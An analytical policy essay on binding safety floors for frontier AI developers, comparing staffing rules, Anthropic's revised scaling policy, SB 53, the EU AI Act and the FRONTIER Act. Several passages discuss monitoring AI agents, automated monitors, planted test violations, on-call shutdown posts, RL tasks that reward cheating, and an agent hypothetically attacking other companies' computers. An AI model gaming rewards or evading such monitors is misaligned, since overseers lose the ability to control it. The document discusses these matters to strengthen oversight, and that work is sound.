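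A rule that sets only total staffing hours can encourage nursing homes to replace nurses with aides. Suppose a home with 100 residents uses 60 nurse hours a day at $45 each and 240 aide hours at $20 each, and a new rule requires 348 hours in total. Adding 48 aide hours would cost $960 a day. Cutting 20 nurse hours and adding 68 aide hours would also meet the rule, but would cost only $460. With a separate minimum of 55 nurse hours, the home could cut only five, and the cheapest way to comply would cost $835. The federal rule protected registered nurses in this way but not licensed practical nurses, who have less training, so homes could still have replaced them with aides.

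Minimum staffing levels also need records that managers can't easily adjust to show compliance. Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around each inspection, but since 2016 they have had to submit daily payroll-based figures. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) used these data to show that staffing fell sharply at weekends and rose around the time of the annual inspection. Homes are not told the inspection date, but they can guess roughly when it is due.

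Daily figures matter because an average can hide dangerously low staffing at weekends. A home that provides 3.9 hours per resident per day on weekdays and 2.43 at weekends averages 3.48 over the week. An inspector who visited on a Sunday evening would see the gap. On ships, an inspector could compare an officer's recorded rest with the port's record of when the ship was loading, since the officer does not control the port's records.

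### Staff moves at Anthropic

No law sets a minimum staffing level for AI developers. California's SB 53 leaves staffing to each developer's own framework. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law, none of which is a minimum number of staff.

Anthropic has moved people to safety work by choice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The effort began in April, when the security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

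Anthropic set strict conditions that each team had to meet before its members could return. Conditions are better than a return date, because a date would let people return even if nobody had fixed the problem. But Anthropic both wrote the conditions and judged when a team had met them. Most teams had met them by early summer, so the move was largely over when the public learned of it.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed further transfers to safety work, some already complete. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the more than 100 people still moving at that point include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. Losing them probably sets back the company's research more than losing the same number of new recruits. However, Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments,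 not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can move the staff back at any time. The number of arrivals is also a poor guide to the size of the safety staff unless the company reports how many people leave.

### What a floor would count when agents do the work

Anthropic's account of its training also describes reviewers falling behind. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that software scores automatically, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but staff had to judge each flag and could not keep up. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use.

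Anthropic responded by stopping new tasks until the checks caught up, though more reviewers might have helped. A company can comply with a required ratio of staff to workload either by hiring people or by doing less.

Deciding what the ratio should measure is harder. The simplest unit is headcount, such as one safety researcher for every four people who make models more capable. A developer with 800 capability staff would need 200 safety researchers. If AI agents then took over half the capability work, the developer could cut its capability staff to 400 and its safety staff to 100 and still meet the minimum. It would be doing as much capability research as before, with half as many people to check it.

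Headcount also doesn't measure the safety research that AI agents do. A team of 50 with thousands of agents might achieve more than a team of 200 without them, and a floor of 200 would make the company hire people it could not use well. A compute floor would cover the agents' work better. But people can refuse to approve a release or tell an outside evaluator about a fault, and a developer could retrain or switch off an agent that did the same. A headcount floor is therefore more useful for preserving independent judgement than for increasing the amount of research.

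Another option is to set the minimum as a ratio of reviewers to agents. Suppose a developer has 30,000 agents working at once, each taking 60 actions an hour, for a total of 1.8 million actions an hour. If its monitors send one action in 20,000 to a person, reviewers receive 90 an hour. At 20 minutes per review, the developer needs 30 reviewers on duty, or about 150 employees to cover every hour of the week.

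A rule requiring one reviewer per 1,000 agents would also require 30 reviewers, but the developer could halve that number by giving each agent twice as much to do. A rule requiring staff to review every flag would avoid this problem, but the developer could set its monitors to flag half as many actions. An auditor would have to plant known violations among the agents' actions and measure how many reached a reviewer and how many the reviewer recognised. This would also catch reviewers who clear their queue by dismissing everything.

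At an AI developer, the closest match to a reactor control room is an on-call post. Someone with the authority to stop the agents would be on duty at all hours, so each post would need about five people. An auditor could trigger a realistic alarm without warning at 4 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response. One person may be far too slow to stop an agent already attacking another company's computers, so software has to act first. Anthropic's monitor for its hacking tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The person on call would then decide whether to stop other agents too.

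| Unit | What it protects | How a developer could meet it cheaply | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | People who can object | Relabel ordinary engineers, or cut capability staff and keep the ratio | Payroll, with definitions written by outsiders |
| Reviewers per agent | Time to examine suspicious actions | Run fewer, busier agents or raise fewer flags | Planted violations |
| On-call posts | Ability to stop agents at any hour | Appoint a junior person who dares not use the power | Unannounced drills |

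Minimums for on-call posts look easiest to enforce, but they protect only the response to an emergency. A rule would also have to define who is qualified, and no licence exists for people who supervise AI agents. Until one does, a regulator could require each person on call to pass timed exercises with simulated incidents, much as the newer American reactor rule requires analysis to support a staffing plan.

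For the rest of a safety organisation, a baseline like Britain's probably fits better than a fixed ratio, because the right number of people may change with every new model. The developer would list the safety work it has to do, show who does it and which parts agents have taken over, and justify any reduction in advance. Under such a rule, before OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, it would have had to show a regulator which people would take over the team's work, and the regulator could have told it to wait.

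## What could make these protections binding on AI developers

A British nuclear operator that wants to employ fewer safety engineers has to justify the cut to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). An AI developer usually has to convince only its own managers and directors, so it can abandon a safety rule after publicising it for years. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with one of the industry's best-known promises.

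### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic was the first company with a framework of this kind, and 11 others followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

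Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general promise. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

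Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, which concern models able to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead has gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
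| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which a company would be under the most pressure to hurry. A developer three months ahead of its rivals could spend at most three months on safeguards before its promise lapsed. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough.

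Critics complain that Anthropic changed the meaning of its promise after others had relied on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an early explanation of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd if that had meant delaying only when other companies did too. But the same explanation discussed escape clauses, and Anthropic could always revise its policy.

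Part of the argument for the change does not depend on what rivals do. If a company must stop for a year when it finds that a model is dangerous, its staff will be under great pressure to find that the model is safe. Removing the forced stop makes an honest risk assessment easier, but it also removes the main reason to finish the safeguards on time. The change therefore probably improves Anthropic's reporting more than its conduct.

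Anthropic's argument about rivals also applies to fewer cases than it may appear to. A long pause could make a developer lose its place at the frontier, but reserving a tenth of its compute for safety would not. Anthropic did keep some duties that apply whatever its rivals do. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and get an outside review if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If it goes ahead largely because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

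None of these duties sets aside specific resources for safety. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy names no amount. Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap public goals, not hard commitments. Its board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and by 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

### Duties to disclose and duties to provide

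A law could require the chemical plant to publish how many inspectors it employs, or to employ at least five. Under the first law, the plant could cut its inspectors to two as long as it disclosed the cut. Publicity might embarrass the owners into hiring more, but only the second law sets a minimum.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published frameworks. But Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California may not have been able to enforce the pause Anthropic promised in its voluntary policy.

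SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law does not require developers to employ safety staff.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to publish evidence and gives the government ways to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write stricter rules. New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie report notes that California has not yet decided how detailed the frameworks must be. If the state required each framework to list safety staff, compute and days of testing, it would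 at least learn how much companies devote to safety when money is tight. It would need to know this before setting a binding minimum.

The European Union comes closer to a duty to provide resources and time for safety work. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet those duties. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) expects companies to assess risk continuously throughout a model's life, give the staff responsible for risk appropriate resources, and give evaluators enough time to do their work.

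The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

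A company could meet a fixed minimum of 50 safety staff by retitling 20 product engineers. Under a duty to provide appropriate resources, the Commission could still object that the work was inadequate. But it would have to prove how much would have been adequate, and the company would know far more about that. Such a duty therefore works best after the regulator has publicly said what was too little in a few real cases.

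### Federal bills in December 2026

No federal law yet protects safety resources at AI developers. The bill that has attracted the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer.

Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large ones would have to retain an independent verification organisation, which is a private body licensed by the government. It could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a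 model's benefits to outweigh the risk that remained.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could provisionally suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, then extend the suspension by 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each extension. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. Neither the White House accord nor the embedded evaluators' contracts give an outsider this power to stop work.

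| | Money or compute | Testing time | Staff | Outside power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No minimum | No minimum | Protection for those who report dangers | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Appropriate to the risk | Enough for evaluators | Appropriate to the risk | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | The Secretary of Commerce |

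Unlike a waiting period, an emergency order requires justification from the government. The FDA could refuse a vaccine whose maker had not followed its volunteers for long enough, even if nobody suspected harm. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce would need to show an imminent danger, which is hardest when the company has done little testing.

A minimum number of days for outside risk assessment would most likely be set in the regulations that would follow the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how companies use outsiders to assess risk and how they decide on internal use. Companies would probably sue, as the nursing homes did over their staffing ratio, arguing that Congress had not clearly authorised the minimum. Writing the authority into the bill would avoid much of that risk.

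The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting it to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Trump will still be president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

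The rewriting also affects what states can do. The July version would stop them from placing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state minimum for safety staff or compute arguably falls outside these areas, but companies would surely claim otherwise. In November Trahan proposed a clause that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States also face political pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

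Two other proposals would go further than disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress also introduced in July, would require some developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026). In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests of models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted the government to block or reverse releases that did not meet high safety standards. He later called for a legal waiting period, which would add a minimum time requirement.

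### Punishing a broken promise

Congress may not act, but existing law might make some promises that companies have already made enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including statements that mislead customers about something that matters to their decisions. The Cato Institute's suggestion that agencies might enforce the White House accord rests mainly on this power. California is already suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law.

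A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for 30 days and its records showed 12, the FTC would have a strong case. Its case over OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute would be weak, because the pledge was vague and customers choosing a chatbot may not have cared about it. Companies' lawyers will therefore advise them to promise less, or to promise only in general terms.

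Consumer law also does not stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, although the FTC can punish it for secretly breaking one. Anthropic published its new policy, so a customer who signed up the following week could not claim that the company had misled her about a pause.

The Cato Institute adds that nobody knows what penalties the government would seek, or whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. The present FTC may not be keen to act. In July it sought comments on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way to federal regulation where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

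### Charters, contracts and insurance

A company's charter is harder to change than its policies. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board and the shareholders must normally both approve a change. A charter could set a minimum share of compute for safety research and require the consent of a special class of shares, held by people with no financial stake in the company, to go below it. Managers could not then waive the minimum before a deadline, because they could not hold the vote in time. But the minimum would not stop people with enough votes to remove it, and a large enough majority of shareholders can already change Anthropic's trust.

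Few outsiders could sue over a breach. Both companies are public benefit corporations. In Delaware, members of the public cannot sue the directors of such a company for neglecting its public purpose, and shareholders generally need a substantial holding to do so. OpenAI's conditions are stronger because two attorneys general can enforce them, but these officials had leverage only because the company wanted to restructure a charity. They have no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

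Governments also have leverage as buyers of AI services. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own purchasing rules, so a state could refuse to buy from developers that did not keep a minimum safety staff. A large developer could refuse to sell on those terms and lose little by giving up one state's contracts. Several big states acting together would have more leverage.

Insurers have enforced safety rules in other industries. American boiler insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the 1860s, because each explosion they prevent saves them a claim. This works when explosions are common enough to predict and cheap enough to insure. An AI insurer would lack a history of claims, and would have a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy.

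Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover, and reserving compute for safety would cut the chance of a claim of that size from 2 to 1 per cent a year. The insurer's expected payments fall from $20 million to $10 million, so it cannot offer a discount much larger than $10 million. If the reserve costs $200 million a year, the developer will ignore the offer. The case for the reserve would be stronger if an accident could do $100 billion of damage, but the insurer would still pay only $1 billion. Insurance could bind a developer if the law required cover, as American law does for nuclear plants, and insurers refused to cover companies without the reserve. Even then, insurers could relax that requirement to win customers, as some flag states accept small crews to attract ships.

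### Agreements between rivals

Conditional promises may be another way to bind developers. One of Anthropic's new promises, for example, applies if every close rival has strong safeguards. If three developers all made this promise and each had good evidence that the other two were being careful, all three would have to be careful. If none had that evidence, all three could carry on as before without breaking their word. Conditional promises therefore don't produce a slowdown by themselves, but they make one possible if somebody can supply the evidence.

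An outside auditor with access to all three companies could confirm that each had reserved 10 per cent of its compute, without telling any of them what the others used it for. The agreement would also need a rule for what happens when one company falls short. If the other two may drop their own reserves at once, one month's shortfall could end the agreement. Giving the company 30 days to restore its reserve would make the agreement more stable, but would also let it cheat for a month.

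Such an agreement might violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. A court might treat a joint delay in releasing models as such a restriction, so the companies would want the government's approval first. A joint minimum for safety compute looks less like a way to raise prices. A new developer could also stay outside the agreement and gain from the others' caution. The White House accord has the same weakness.

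### Objections to binding floors

Opponents of unilateral floors say that they make a company lose its lead, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause. The size of the loss depends on the floor. Suppose a developer gives capability research 56 per cent of its compute and safety research 4 per cent, roughly Anthropic's estimated split. Raising safety to 10 per cent by taking compute from capability research would leave the latter with 50 per cent. If capability advances with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would run about 5.5 per cent slower, and a year's progress would take about three weeks longer. A company with a lead of several months could accept that delay. A company only a month ahead would lose most of its lead in a year, and would need a law or an agreement covering its rivals.

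Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly in this field. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon stop working as intended.

The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds every two years, but the regulator could only raise them. If a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to produce in 2026, and better methods halve that each year, a developer could produce it with 5 × 10^25 by 2029. That is half the law's threshold, which only Congress could lower. A floor on safety resources would need an agency that could raise or lower it, with enough notice that a company could not get it lowered to meet a particular deadline.

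Safety work is hard to define, which is a good reason to start collecting figures now. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already uses a measure of AI spending to decide which companies it covers, but that measure combines training and development with security and evaluation. Asking companies to report security and evaluation separately would supply part of the baseline that a regulator needs before setting a floor. It would also fix a small perverse effect. A developer with high enough revenue that had spent $9.8 billion on training and $300 million on evaluation over three years would pass the $10 billion line for very large developers only because of its evaluation spending.

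Axios expected critics to accuse Amodei of proposing strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The accusation is reasonable if a minimum safety requirement costs every company the same amount. A minimum of 50 safety staff would be trivial for a developer with 5,000 employees but might ruin one with 60. A minimum set as a share of compute or staff would grow with the company, and the law can exempt small developers altogether. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties would start only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which leaves out nearly every start-up. But exemptions would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. The Cato Institute also worries that smaller developers had no say in the White House accord's rules, which may one day apply to them.

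The last common objection is that no regulator has inspectors who understand these models. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the federal bill, which would give that office 180 days to write three sets of rules. California also needs a stronger supply of evaluators, according to the Carnegie report. Licensing private verifiers would spread the work, though developers would hire them. The federal bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

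This objection applies more to judging risk than to floors. Deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk takes rare expertise, and a verifier who has it may still be wrong. An inspector with access to records and a little persistence can find out whether evaluators had a model for 30 days, or whether someone with the power to stop its agents was on duty on a Sunday night. A new regulator could begin with those checks while it recruited people who could judge the quality of the testing.
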